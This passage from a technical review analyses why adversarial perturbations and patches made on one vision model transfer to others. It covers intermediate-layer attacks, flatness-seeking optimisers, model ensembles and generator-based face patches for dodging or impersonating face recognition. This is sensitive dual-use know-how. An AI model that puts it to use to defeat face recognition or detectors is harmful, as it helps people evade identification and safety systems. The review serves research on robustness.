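$$\max_{\delta} \; p(y_t \mid z_\delta) + \eta\,\frac{\|z_\delta - z_0\|_2}{\|z_0\|_2} - \gamma\, C_\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y_t$ is the chosen class, and $z_0$ and $z_\delta$ are the surrogate's features at one intermediate layer, before and after the perturbation. A small extra network, trained on these features, estimates the probability $p$ that they come from an image of the chosen class. The middle term rewards features that differ from those of the starting image. $C_\delta$ is the baseline's cross-entropy loss, and the constants $\eta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. Versions that use several layers average the first two terms over them.

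The table shows how often two unseen models gave the chosen class as their top prediction, in per cent, averaged over 4,000 images.

| Objective on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Output and one intermediate layer | 46.9 | 30.6 |
| Output and two intermediate layers | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Output and four intermediate layers | 65.8 | 48.1 |

Adding one intermediate layer raised transfer to DenseNet-121 from 10.1% to 46.9%. The output-only search therefore missed images within the budget that transfer far better.

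This doesn't quite complete the test, because Inkawhich and colleagues give no surrogate success rates for the experiment. The output-only search could have failed on ResNet-50 as well, though that seems unlikely with 200 iterations and no limit on how far a pixel can move.

DenseNet-121 was also not strictly unseen, because Inkawhich and colleagues chose which layers of ResNet-50 to attack by measuring transfer to DenseNet-121 on 200 held-out images. They did not use VGG-16 to choose layers, so its rise from 6.1% to 30.6% is better evidence of transfer to an unseen model. The extra networks also bring in information from the surrogate's training images that the baseline doesn't use.

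The main experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues comes closer to a proper test. Its attacks started from ordinary photographs and ran for ten iterations with an epsilon of 16, and each success rate is an average over 75,000 attacks. An attack on one intermediate layer, without the output term, made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen class 19.4% of the time, compared with 3.0% for an output-only attack with momentum. Yet they conclude that this attack does not reliably produce the chosen class on the surrogate itself. Within the same search space, the intermediate-layer attack is weaker at the surrogate's output but stronger on other models, which fits the description of overfitting by the output-only attack.

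They also measured the disruption at each layer of both networks, meaning how much the perturbation raised the probability that the layer's features belonged to the chosen class. A rise from 0.05 to 0.95, for example, is a disruption of 0.90. The output-only attack caused high disruption in the last few layers of the surrogate and very little anywhere in the unseen model. The intermediate-layer attack disrupted the middle layers of both, but its effect dropped sharply in the last few layers, which explains why it was unreliable on the surrogate.

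The output-only search seems to have exploited how the surrogate's final layers turn features into labels, without making the features themselves resemble the chosen class. Other models have different final layers, so the effect did not transfer to them.

The surrogate's output can still be useful. Restoring the output term to the one-layer attack raised success on DenseNet-121 from 19.4% to 40.3%. With five layers, it raised success from 38.6% to 57.9%. But the same term lowered success against two DenseNet-121 models trained to recognise 15 broad categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from 45.5% to 36.3% on one and from 45.5% to 37.5% on the other. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the class boundaries differed too much for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide. Whether a search has overfitted therefore depends partly on which unseen model we test it on.

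For patches, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar failure. It tested models that label every part of a street scene, such as road, pavement or car. A patch made on one model, PIDNet-L, lowered that model's score from 0.8996 to 0.7914 but had practically no more effect on the other models than a patch of random noise. The test photographs were new, so the patch was specific to PIDNet-L and had not merely overfitted its training images. But a drop of 0.11 leaves plenty of room for a stronger patch on PIDNet-L, so the search may also have missed a better optimum.

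### Many optima of about the same height

If poor local optima were the main problem, restarts should often reach very different surrogate losses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this for small perturbations of whole images, using the basic iterative attack on two sets of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For each of several test images, it started the search from 100,000 random points inside the permitted box and ran each search until the loss stopped rising.

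The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The searches ended about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the endpoints had little in common beyond their loss. Along a straight line from one endpoint to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

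Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist, but they claim that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them, since 100,000 restarts did not. For an attacker who can only follow gradients, one restart is therefore about as good as another on the surrogate.

It need not be as good on an unseen model. If $a$ and $b$ have the same surrogate score, the first bracket in the equation for the test is zero, and

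$$U(b) - U(a) = G(a) - G(b).$$

Any difference in transfer then comes entirely from the gap, which the attacker can't calculate without the unseen model. Two almost perpendicular perturbations change the image in nearly unrelated ways, and one may fool the unseen model when the other doesn't. An attacker who ran a thousand searches and kept the perturbation with the highest surrogate loss would be choosing based on small differences that may have nothing to do with transfer.

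These results may not carry over to patches, because Mądry and colleagues perturbed one small image at a time, whereas a universal patch must work on thousands of photographs, often in different positions. The limited evidence from detectors is compatible with these results. Changing the random seed made little difference to Yan and colleagues' results on YOLOv5 or in the earlier tests on YOLOv3.

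Local optima appear to be a bigger problem for the stripes and chevrons than for searches over individual pixels, perhaps because the patterns have so few adjustable values. A search over thousands of pixels has many directions in which to escape from a poor point, and may have many good endpoints to reach, while a search over only colours, an angle and a width has fewer ways out. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the number of adjustable values while keeping everything else the same.

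Mądry and colleagues did not test whether their many endpoints transfer equally well. An experimenter could use the same design to test this for patches, by saving the result of each restart and comparing its surrogate loss with its success on unseen models. If the patches with higher losses transferred better, it would be worth searching harder on the surrogate. If patches with nearly equal losses transferred very differently, extra restarts would be of little use without some other way to choose between them. The two face searches that both fooled ArcFace every time might suggest the second outcome.

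## Which changes to the optimiser find solutions that transfer better?

The best-known change is momentum. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it steadies the search and helps it escape poor local maxima. White-box success rates are a poor test of this claim, because the search without momentum in Wang and colleagues' review already fooled its surrogate nearly every time, so momentum had almost no room to raise the rate. A better test would compare the final surrogate losses with and without momentum, from the same starting points.

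Xiao and colleagues use momentum in every gradient search in their tables of results on faces, so these results can't show whether momentum helps patches transfer. They do show that adding random resizing and gradient smoothing to momentum does not always improve transfer.

### Resizing and smoothing on face patches

TAP-MIM is the search with momentum alone, and TAP-TIDIM adds the other two techniques. The table gives the dodging rates, in per cent, that Xiao and colleagues report on CelebA-HQ with the eyeglass frame.

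| Surrogate | Unseen model | TAP-MIM | TAP-TIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 18.00 | 29.75 |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 64.75 | 70.50 |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 69.50 | 49.25 |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| FaceNet | CosFace | 21.00 | 15.25 |

The extra techniques improved transfer when ArcFace was the surrogate and reduced it with either of the other two surrogates. The pattern is the same in all six LFW rows. The drop from 69.50% to 49.25% is 81 pairs out of 400, or about six standard errors, so the choice of photographs can't explain it. White-box success rose to at least 99.75% for every surrogate on both datasets.

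Results were better for impersonation, where transfer rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All three drops were on ArcFace. In one of them, with patches made on FaceNet for CelebA-HQ, white-box success rose from 83.00% to 97.75% while success on ArcFace fell from 24.00% to 18.00%. We would expect this pattern from overfitting to the surrogate, which these techniques were meant to prevent.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that TAP-TIDIM outperforms TAP-MIM. Among the open models, this is true for most impersonation results, but for dodging only when ArcFace is the surrogate.

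Smoothing may be the cause, but nobody has tested it separately from resizing on the face patches. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, added each technique separately to their own attack on whole images, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Resizing raised transfer to all six unseen models. Smoothing raised it by 10 to 21 percentage points on the three adversarially trained models but lowered it on the three ordinary ones, for example from 88.2% to 83.4% on ResNet-50.

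### Why a flat peak might transfer

Other changes to the search aim for flat optima. Networks whose weights lie in a broad, flat region of low training loss tend to do better on new images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) assumes, by analogy, that an adversarial example on a flat peak of the surrogate's loss will transfer better than one on a sharp peak.

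A simple case shows when this would be true. Suppose the unseen model's landscape is a copy of the surrogate's, moved sideways by some unknown shift $s$ no larger than $\rho$. Then $U(x) = S(x+s)$, and therefore

$$U(x) \ge \min_{\|n\| \le \rho} S(x+n).$$

The unseen model's score is then at least as high as the worst surrogate score near $x$. On a sharp peak this minimum is low, because the surrogate score drops quickly as we move away from the peak.

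Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), from 2022, maximises this worst nearby score. In each iteration, it takes several gradient steps away from the current image to find a nearby point where the attack is weakest. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies the resulting step to the current image. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* explains that RAP begins with ordinary iterations and adds the inner search later, because starting it too early can keep the attack from reaching a region of high loss.

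The 2023 paper's attack, PGN (short for penalising gradient norm), subtracts a penalty for steepness instead:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \xi} \; \big[\, L(g(x'), y) - \lambda \,\|\nabla L(g(x'+n), y)\|_2 \,\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the size of the neighbourhood, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to a gentler slope relative to a higher loss. The inner minimum selects the steepest slope in the neighbourhood.

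Neither method would help the attacker in the invented landscape with two peaks, where the unseen model shares only the lower one. Within a distance of 1, the worst score is 1.10 around the lower peak and 1.84 around the higher one, so the higher peak still scores better under RAP even though it doesn't transfer.

For PGN, the steepest slope within that distance is about 0.86 times the height of the peak, so a peak of height $h$ scores $h(1 - 0.86\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.17, the taller peak scores higher. When $\lambda$ is above that, both peaks score below zero, and the score is highest far from either of them, where the surface is flat and the attack achieves nothing.

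The unseen model in this example lacks a peak altogether, and a sideways shift can't cause that. Flatness protects against small displacements between two landscapes, but the attacker can't use it to work out which peaks other models have.

Qiu and colleagues link the two methods through a third, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), an earlier version of their attack. NCS samples points around the image, moves each to a weaker spot nearby, and maximises the average loss minus $\lambda$ times its standard deviation. With one sample and a suitable neighbourhood, this reduces to RAP. Without the move to weaker spots, and with a small neighbourhood, it approximates PGN. The reason is that over a short distance the loss is almost a straight slope, and for uniform samples up to $\xi$ away in each pixel,

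$$\sigma \approx \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{3}}\, \|\nabla L\|_2.$$

A small spread and a small gradient are then the same property. The paper's derivation has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This appears to be a mistake, since the errors in different directions average out rather than add up. It doesn't affect the link with PGN, because the factor is absorbed into the constant, but it would matter to anyone who used the formula to convert one method's $\lambda$ into the other's.

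### Flatness and transfer across nine attacks

If the hypothesis is right, flatter examples should transfer better. Qiu and colleagues tested this by running nine attacks on 100 images, with ResNet-50 and then Inception v3 as the surrogate. They sampled 100 points around each finished example and calculated the loss slope, which is the average change in loss divided by the distance moved. They then measured how well the examples transferred to a group of other classifiers.

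The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attacks from MI to EMI are momentum methods and their extensions. The cost column gives the number of gradient calculations per image.

| Attack | Cost | Loss slope | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | 0.4403 | 58.25 |
| NI | 10 | 0.3997 | 62.75 |
| PI | 10 | 0.3354 | 68.63 |
| VMI | 200 | 0.3488 | 79.25 |
| VNI | 200 | 0.3176 | 83.85 |
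| EMI | 200 | 0.3690 | 79.13 |
| RAP | 3,100 | 0.0647 | 79.63 |
| PGN | 400 | 0.1003 | 89.38 |
| NCS | 200 | 0.0634 | 94.00 |

The rank correlation between slope and transfer is −0.90 here and −0.87 for Inception v3. A value of −1 would mean that the flatter of any two attacks always transferred better. Qiu and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of the loss around each example, and report correlations of −0.92 and −1. Recalculating them from the published table gives −0.88 and −0.95. These are still strong correlations, but the reported −1 can't be right, because PI has a lower standard deviation than VNI on Inception v3 and transfers worse.

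Flatness explains the differences between individual methods less well. If it alone determined transfer, RAP would have come second. RAP found flatter examples than PGN, but PGN's transferred about ten points better on both surrogates. RAP's examples were also more than five times flatter than VMI's and EMI's, but their transfer was nearly the same on ResNet-50.

The attacks also differ in how much computation they used. The three that used the least were also the three worst at transfer, so computation may explain some of the correlation. It can't be the whole explanation, because RAP used over 15 times as many gradients as NCS and transferred worse.

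All of the examples fooled their surrogates, so differences in white-box success don't explain the ranking, but the examples could still have reached different losses. A flat peak may transfer well because it is flat, or because the method that found it also reached a higher loss. The table doesn't include the losses, so it can't be used to tell which.

Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Qiu and colleagues ran their main comparison of attacks on ordinary classifiers ten times, and the standard deviation of the transfer rates was at most 1.59 points. NCS's 5.4-point lead over PGN when examples were transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v4, for instance, is therefore unlikely to be luck.

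Their later attack, maximin expected flatness, is based on the distinction between worst-case and average flatness. RAP and PGN search for the worst nearby point, which can change abruptly from one iteration to the next. Other attacks average over the neighbourhood, which gives steadier steps but may leave them in a flat region where the loss is mediocre. In a test on 100 images, the gradients of successive updates had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.25 for the worst-case methods and 0.38 to 0.88 for the averaging ones. The new attack averages the loss over small neighbourhoods and then improves the worst of those averages. Qiu and colleagues report that it beats PGN by 4% with half the computation and by 8% with the same amount.

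### Flat, but too low

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that momentum attacks find high, narrow peaks that transfer badly, while attacks like PGN find flat regions but lose attack strength.

This is visible in targeted attacks, which are harder, so white-box success is not always close to 100%. Niu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a budget of 16 and tested nine models, three of them adversarially trained. The table gives success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the averages cover only the eight unseen models.

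| Attack | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, unseen | Targeted, ResNet-50 | Targeted, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 99.8 | 28.6 | 98.1 | 0.0 |
| RAP | 99.6 | 46.1 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| PGN | 98.6 | 73.8 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 99.3 | 79.9 | 90.7 | 8.5 |

PGN's targeted attack failed on its surrogate model half the time. Momentum succeeded on 98.1% of the same images with the same budget, so PGN missed a solution that existed for many of them. PGN's examples still transferred better. By the earlier test, PGN has a larger search shortfall than momentum but a smaller gap between surrogate and unseen models.

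The published averages include results on the surrogate, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better transfer. On targeted attacks, momentum averages 10.9% and PGN 6.8%, but momentum's examples hardly ever worked on another model.

Gradient-guided sampling is meant to reduce both problems. Before each step, it computes gradients at 20 points around the current image and averages them. Ordinary random sampling chooses these points independently. Guided sampling keeps the distance random but sets each pixel's direction by the sign of the previous sample's gradient. If a pixel is at 120 and the random distance is 10, ordinary sampling uses 110 or 130 with equal probability, while guided sampling uses 130 if the previous gradient for that pixel was positive and 110 if it was negative.

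Niu and colleagues also tried momentum inside the sampling loop, guiding each sample by the running total of all previous samples' gradients. Success on the surrogate barely changed, from 97.3% with random sampling to 97.5%, while average success on the unseen models fell from 63.7% to 58.8%. They attribute the drop to the first few noisy gradients, which kept influencing every later sample. Using only the latest gradient raised success to 99.3% on the surrogate and 79.9% on the unseen models. Whether momentum helps therefore depends on where in the algorithm it is applied.

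Random sampling without guidance accounted for most of the improvement over the momentum attack. It raised average transfer from 28.6% to 63.7%, while success on the surrogate dropped slightly. The method averages gradients over a neighbourhood, which requires 20 gradient calculations per step.

The advantage of guidance also depends on the surrogate. When Niu and colleagues used Inception v3, targeted success on unseen models averaged 1.5% with guided sampling and 0.15% with PGN. Success on Inception v3 itself was 76.0% with guided sampling, 50.3% with PGN and 95.3% with momentum. Closing the gap between guided sampling and momentum on Inception v3 would not necessarily have improved transfer.

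Combining these methods with transformations can help. Adding random resizing to guided sampling raised the untargeted average over all nine models, this time including ResNet-50, from 82.08% to 90.13%. Adding a transformation of the image's frequencies instead lowered the average slightly, to 80.74%. The experiments cover only whole-image perturbations, so it is unknown whether guided sampling would help a patch.

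### What the 2025 bound promises

*Seeking Flat Minima* gives the flatness hypothesis its most explicit mathematical support. It measures risk, meaning how badly an attack fails, so lower is better. Let $R_U(x)$ be the expected risk over the population of unseen models, and $\hat R_S(x)$ the average risk on the attacker's $K$ surrogates. Then, with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of surrogates,

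$$R_U(x) \le \hat R_S(x) + \underbrace{\Big[\max_{\|n\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x+n) - \hat R_S(x)\Big]}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{c_1} D + c_2 r}_{\text{surrogate-target shift}} + \;\varepsilon_K.$$

The shift term compares the surrogate population with the unseen population. It covers only perturbations that work on the surrogates, meaning those with a risk of at most $r$, since differences on harmless images don't matter to an attacker. $D$ measures the largest discrepancy between the two populations over those perturbations. In the simplest version, this is the largest difference in average loss. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ must satisfy a condition given in the paper. The last term, $\varepsilon_K$, accounts for the attacker having only a sample of surrogates.

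When the first two terms are added, $\hat R_S(x)$ cancels, leaving only the worst risk nearby. If the worst nearby risk is 0.3 for two examples, the bound is the same for both, even if one has a risk of 0.29 at its centre and lies on a plateau while the other has a risk of 0.05 and lies in a sharp dip. The theorem therefore supports searching for points whose neighbours also work well, but not favouring flatness for its own sake.

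The bound assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from one population. Its last term has $K-1$ in the denominator, so the bound is undefined when the attacker has only one surrogate, as in most of the patch experiments described so far.

With few surrogates, $\varepsilon_K$ is far larger than the loss, which runs from 0 to 1. For a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels, four surrogates, $\delta = 0.05$ and a radius $\rho$ equal to the budget, it is more than 20. The attacker would need over 1,300 independent surrogates to bring it below 1. A larger $\rho$ reduces this term but raises the worst nearby risk. The inequality is useful as a list of things to control, but it can't predict a success rate.

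It is also only an upper bound, so the actual risk may stay the same or rise when the bound is lowered. The paper states that sharpness alone does not guarantee high transferability, and criticises RAP for ignoring the shift between models.

Its own attack addresses both. It selects surrogates from four groups, namely convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with either ordinary or adversarial training. It then finds a separate worst nearby point for each surrogate, because a single compromise point would be less damaging to each. According to the paper, the search for flatness and the variety of surrogates both contribute to transfer.

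### Flat in the image or flat in the weights

All of these attacks measure flatness in the input, meaning how much the attack loss changes when the pixels change and the surrogate stays fixed. Flatness can also be defined over the surrogate's weights, as how much the surrogate's loss changes when its weights change. The two are easy to confuse, and Niu and colleagues define flat maxima in terms of small changes to the model's parameters, although their method changes only the image.

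Flatness in the weights is a property of the surrogate, decided before the search for a patch begins. Sharpness-aware training, for example, chooses weights $w$ that keep the training loss low even after the worst small change $v$:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; L_{\text{train}}(w+v).$$

RAP applied this idea to pixels. *Going Further* (2023) instead studies the surrogate, and connects flatness with early stopping, which means ending the surrogate's training early. Training for flatness or stopping early gives the attacker a different surrogate, as a new training seed would, whereas RAP uses the existing one. Better transfer from an early-stopped surrogate is therefore no evidence that flat peaks in input space transfer better.

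Changing an image can have the same effect as changing the weights of a model's first layer. If that layer multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, adding $n$ to the image adds $Wn$ to that layer's output. Adding $V$ to the weights, with $Vx = Wn$, would have the same effect for that image. Testing the neighbours of an image therefore covers some possible changes to the first layer, but not changes to the later layers, where two independently trained models also differ.

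### More surrogates, real or improvised

An attacker with several surrogates can look for a point that suits all of them. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, the source of the common-weakness method (CWA), starts from a quadratic approximation. Near surrogate $i$'s own local optimum $p_i$, the loss is roughly

$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i (x-p_i),$$

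where the matrix $H_i$ (the Hessian) describes how the surface curves. The attack loses little on surrogate $i$ if the surface is flat or if $x$ is close to $p_i$. A common weakness is a point that satisfies both conditions for every surrogate as far as possible.

In one dimension, suppose two surrogates have peaks at 1 and 5, each with a curvature of −1. The midpoint is 2 away from each peak, so its value is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ below the peak on both surrogates. If the peaks are at 2.5 and 3.5, the midpoint is only 0.125 below them. Halving the curvature would halve the original drop, but moving the peaks four times closer together divides it by 16.

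This takes into account the distance between the optima of different models, which RAP and PGN don't do because that distance can't be measured on a single surrogate. It still requires the unseen model to have an optimum near the same place. The paper reports that both flatness and closeness correlate strongly with transfer, especially when the ensemble is small.

The CWA paper also optimises adversarial patches on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 together and tests them on eight detectors. To attribute better transfer to the common weakness rather than to the second surrogate, the baseline must use the same two detectors with an ordinary average of their losses.

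Huang and colleagues' self-ensemble method, T-SEA, uses a single surrogate detector but varies the training at each step. It slightly alters the training images, randomly rescales the output of some of the detector's internal blocks, and blanks out a random square of the patch. The patch must therefore work on many slightly different detectors, and with part of it missing. Rescaling the blocks resembles changing the weights, and blanking out a square changes the input, so T-SEA encourages flatness in both the weights and the input without measuring either.

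As described earlier, T-SEA gained a lot over the ordinary attack with YOLOv2 as the surrogate. This is the strongest evidence in this group that changing the search improves patches, as opposed to whole-image perturbations. But T-SEA's altered copies all come from the same trained detector, so if YOLOv2 has a weakness that no other detector shares, most of the copies will probably have it too.

### Does flatness itself cause better transfer?

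The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 PGN paper, which added a gradient penalty to the basic iterative attack and to the momentum attack, and reports that it significantly improved the transfer of both. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation across nine attacks, because the penalty is the intended difference between the searches with and without it. But besides the flatness of the result, the penalty also changes the path of the search and may change the final loss on the surrogate, as PGN's weak targeted attacks show.

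*Transferability Bound Theory* (2023) disputes the flatness hypothesis. It derives its own bound on transfer and concludes that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer. Comparing RAP's results with PGN's illustrates this in practice.

More recent papers mostly respond by refining their definition of flatness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that methods which compare losses within a neighbourhood can miss truly flat regions if the neighbourhood is too small. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) argues that RAP and PGN control only first-order properties and leave the curvature unexplored. Both may be right, but the hypothesis becomes difficult to refute if each counterexample leads to a new measure of flatness.

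The size of the neighbourhood is another reason to doubt that flat peaks cause the better transfer. Niu and colleagues sample up to 32 brightness levels away from the current image, twice the budget, and Qiu and colleagues also found that transfer peaked at this distance. Noise that large changes a picture substantially, and averaging gradients over the noisy copies is much like averaging over resized copies, which *Seeking Flat Minima* classifies as a way to imitate other models. The sampling attacks could work because they make the surrogate behave like a more varied group of models, with the flat peak as a side effect.

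The restart experiment proposed earlier could separate these explanations if the experimenter also measured flatness and kept only the results with nearly equal surrogate losses. If the flatter ones transferred better, neither attack strength nor computation could explain it, because both would be the same for every example. The nine-attack comparison can't separate the explanations because each attack uses a different method. For patches, the experimenter would have to measure flatness only over the pixels inside the mask, since the search can't change any others, and average it over many pictures.

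## Does confining the search to natural or simple patterns help?

The optimisers compared so far can return any patch the budget allows. Another approach rules out most of those patches before the search begins, in the hope that the rest will work on many models. Xiao and colleagues did this with a face generator, and two studies from 2026 used painted bands and coloured polygons.

### Searching a generator instead of pixels

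A generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Xiao and colleagues mainly used StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of faces. Changing its latent vector changes features of the face, such as the colour of the eyes or the thickness of the eyebrows. Their method, GenAP (short for generative adversarial patch), searches for a latent vector $s$ instead of pixel values:

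$$\max_{s} \; L_g(x, x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \odot (1-M) = x_s \odot (1-M), \quad x \odot M = h(s) \odot M.$$

The first constraint, also used in the pixel search, keeps the photograph unchanged outside the mask. The second requires everything inside the mask to come from a generated face $h(s)$.

1. Turn the current latent vector into a complete face. The first vector is random.
2. Cut out the part of that face under the mask and paste it onto the attacker's photograph.
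3. Compute the objective on the surrogate and work back through both the surrogate and the generator to the gradient for $s$.
4. Update $s$ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately.

The search runs for 100 passes with a learning rate of 0.01.

According to Xiao and colleagues, a good restricted space needs enough capacity, meaning that it contains patches that defeat the surrogate. It also has to be regular, meaning that the surrogate and the unseen models respond to its patches in related ways. In terms of the earlier test, capacity allows a high surrogate score and regularity keeps the gap between the two scores small.

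With ArcFace as the surrogate, GenAP's impersonation patches fooled CosFace 58.25% of the time and FaceNet 46.25% on CelebA-HQ. The better pixel search, which started from the chosen person's face, reached 49.75% and 34.25%. But the two searches had different limits, since the pixel search had to stay within 40 of a photograph, while GenAP could use any face the generator can produce.

Dodging gives a fairer comparison because its pixel search had an epsilon of 255 and could have returned any GenAP patch. On CelebA-HQ, GenAP transferred better than both pixel searches in all six combinations of surrogate and unseen model, beating the better one by 13.75 to 49 percentage points. Both kinds of patch fooled their surrogates at least 98% of the time. The pixel search had little room to improve its white-box success, so its weak transfer looks like overfitting.

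The dodging test lacks a control in which the face is randomly generated. Pasting a stranger's eyes over the attacker's might defeat many models without any search.

### Faces, cars and random weights

In the most informative ablation, Xiao and colleagues changed only the generator's weights and kept the StyleGAN2 architecture and latent space the same. The table gives impersonation rates in per cent on CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

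| Generator | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, random weights | 26.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | 98.50 | 9.50 | 10.75 |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | 100.00 | 58.25 | 46.25 |
| StyleGAN, trained on faces | 100.00 | 55.00 | 42.50 |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | 67.50 | 23.75 | 21.25 |

The generators in the first two rows fail for different reasons. The untrained generator lacks capacity, since the search rarely found a patch that fooled even ArcFace. The car generator has enough capacity but little regularity. Its patches fooled ArcFace almost every time but CosFace less than one time in ten.

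The car result also rules out the simple explanation that GenAP succeeds because smooth, realistic textures transfer better than noise. Patches from the car generator transferred much worse than pixel patches that started from the attacker's own face (36.75% on CosFace). Some of that difference may come from the pixel search's tighter limit, which kept it close to a real face. But that limit doesn't affect the comparison between the car and face generators, which suggests that facial content is the main cause of GenAP's success.

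ProGAN has an older design, and its failures resemble those of the untrained generator. Although it produces faces, a third of its patches failed on ArcFace.

### How much freedom should the search have?

StyleGAN2 converts a random vector in a space called Z into an intermediate vector in a space called W. The intermediate vector controls every layer of the generator. A search can adjust either vector, give each layer its own intermediate vector (the W+ space), or adjust the noise inputs that set fine details. Xiao and colleagues compared these options using the generator trained on faces.

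| Latent space | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 20.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Z | 41.75 | 11.25 | 8.00 |
| W | 95.75 | 47.75 | 38.25 |
| W+ | 100.00 | 57.50 | 46.25 |
| W+ and noise | 100.00 | 58.25 | 46.25 |

With the noise inputs held fixed, any picture available in Z is also available in W, and any in W is also in W+. These search spaces are nested, like the boxes with different epsilons, but here transfer only rose as the space grew. Restricting the search helped only up to a point, and the most restricted spaces gave the weakest patches on both the surrogate and the unseen models.

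Z may contain better patches than the search found. Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 100 steps of 0.01 can move it by about 1. The numbers in a random Z vector have a standard deviation of 1, and two independent draws typically differ by about 1.4. The search could therefore explore only near its starting point. A longer search would show whether Z itself or the number of steps limited the result to 41.75%.

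*DAP* (2023) shows the same trade-off with generated patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv3-tiny. It limits the length of the latent vector, because vectors closer to the origin are more likely to produce realistic pictures. Tight limits gave natural-looking patches that fooled the detector less well, and looser limits gave more effective ones. This test used only the attacked detector, so it is evidence about how strong an attack the limits allow, not about transfer.

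### The exception with FaceNet

GenAP did not beat the pixel search with every surrogate. The table gives impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ for patches made on FaceNet, including the copy-and-paste attack from the section on starting points.

| Attack | FaceNet (surrogate) | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting the chosen person's face, no search | 30.00 | 47.25 | 37.00 |
| Pixel search from the chosen person's face | 97.75 | 30.00 | 33.00 |
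| GenAP | 90.25 | 27.50 | 24.50 |
| GenAP with random resizing | 96.50 | 21.75 | 20.25 |
| Pixel search from the attacker's face | 97.75 | 18.00 | 22.00 |

The pixel search from the chosen person's face beat GenAP by 2.5 points on ArcFace, which is only 10 pairs out of 400 and could be chance. Its 8.5-point lead on CosFace is less likely to be chance. On LFW, GenAP was ahead on ArcFace (24.50% to 16.50%) and the two were level on CosFace.

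Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but they also write that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting, and take this as evidence that GenAP does more than reproduce the chosen person's features. With FaceNet as the surrogate, however, pasting transferred better to both unseen models on both datasets, without using any gradients.

FaceNet's gradients probably mislead a latent search the same way they misled the pixel search. GenAP also starts from a random face and has no constraint keeping it near the chosen person, whereas the better pixel search had to stay within 40 of that person's photograph.

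Random resizing raised GenAP's success on its surrogate, FaceNet, from 90.25% to 96.50% but lowered its transfer to both unseen models. A search can therefore overfit its surrogate even when every candidate comes from a face generator. Resizing also reduced GenAP's transfer in all 12 dodging comparisons with the eyeglass frame, by 2.5 to 17.25 points, although the paper describes GenAP as performing similarly with and without resizing.

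The GenAP success rates in *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) were most likely copied from the 2021 paper, so they don't count as a replication. *SAP-DIFF* lists rates for the same three models and two datasets, for what it describes as 500 pairs of photographs. All six rates equal the best ones in the 2021 paper to the last digit, including 58.25%, which is not a whole number of pairs out of 500.

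### How much of the gain is plain content?

If a patch is large enough to show a ship, a model that outputs "ship" is not obviously wrong. We can measure this effect using the image classification experiments by Xiao and colleagues, because they include generated pictures that no search has altered.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a generator that accepts a class label. The simplest attack generates a picture of the target class and pastes the middle of it into the photograph. A second attack keeps the label fixed and searches the latent space. A third searches the W+ and noise spaces without setting the label to the target class. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label, averaged over the four unseen models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

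| Patch | Pixel search | Generated picture, no search | Generator search, target class set | Generator search, no class set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| 12 × 12 | 26.4 | 12.7 | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 80.1 | 25.6 |
| 24 × 24 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 98.9 | 38.9 |

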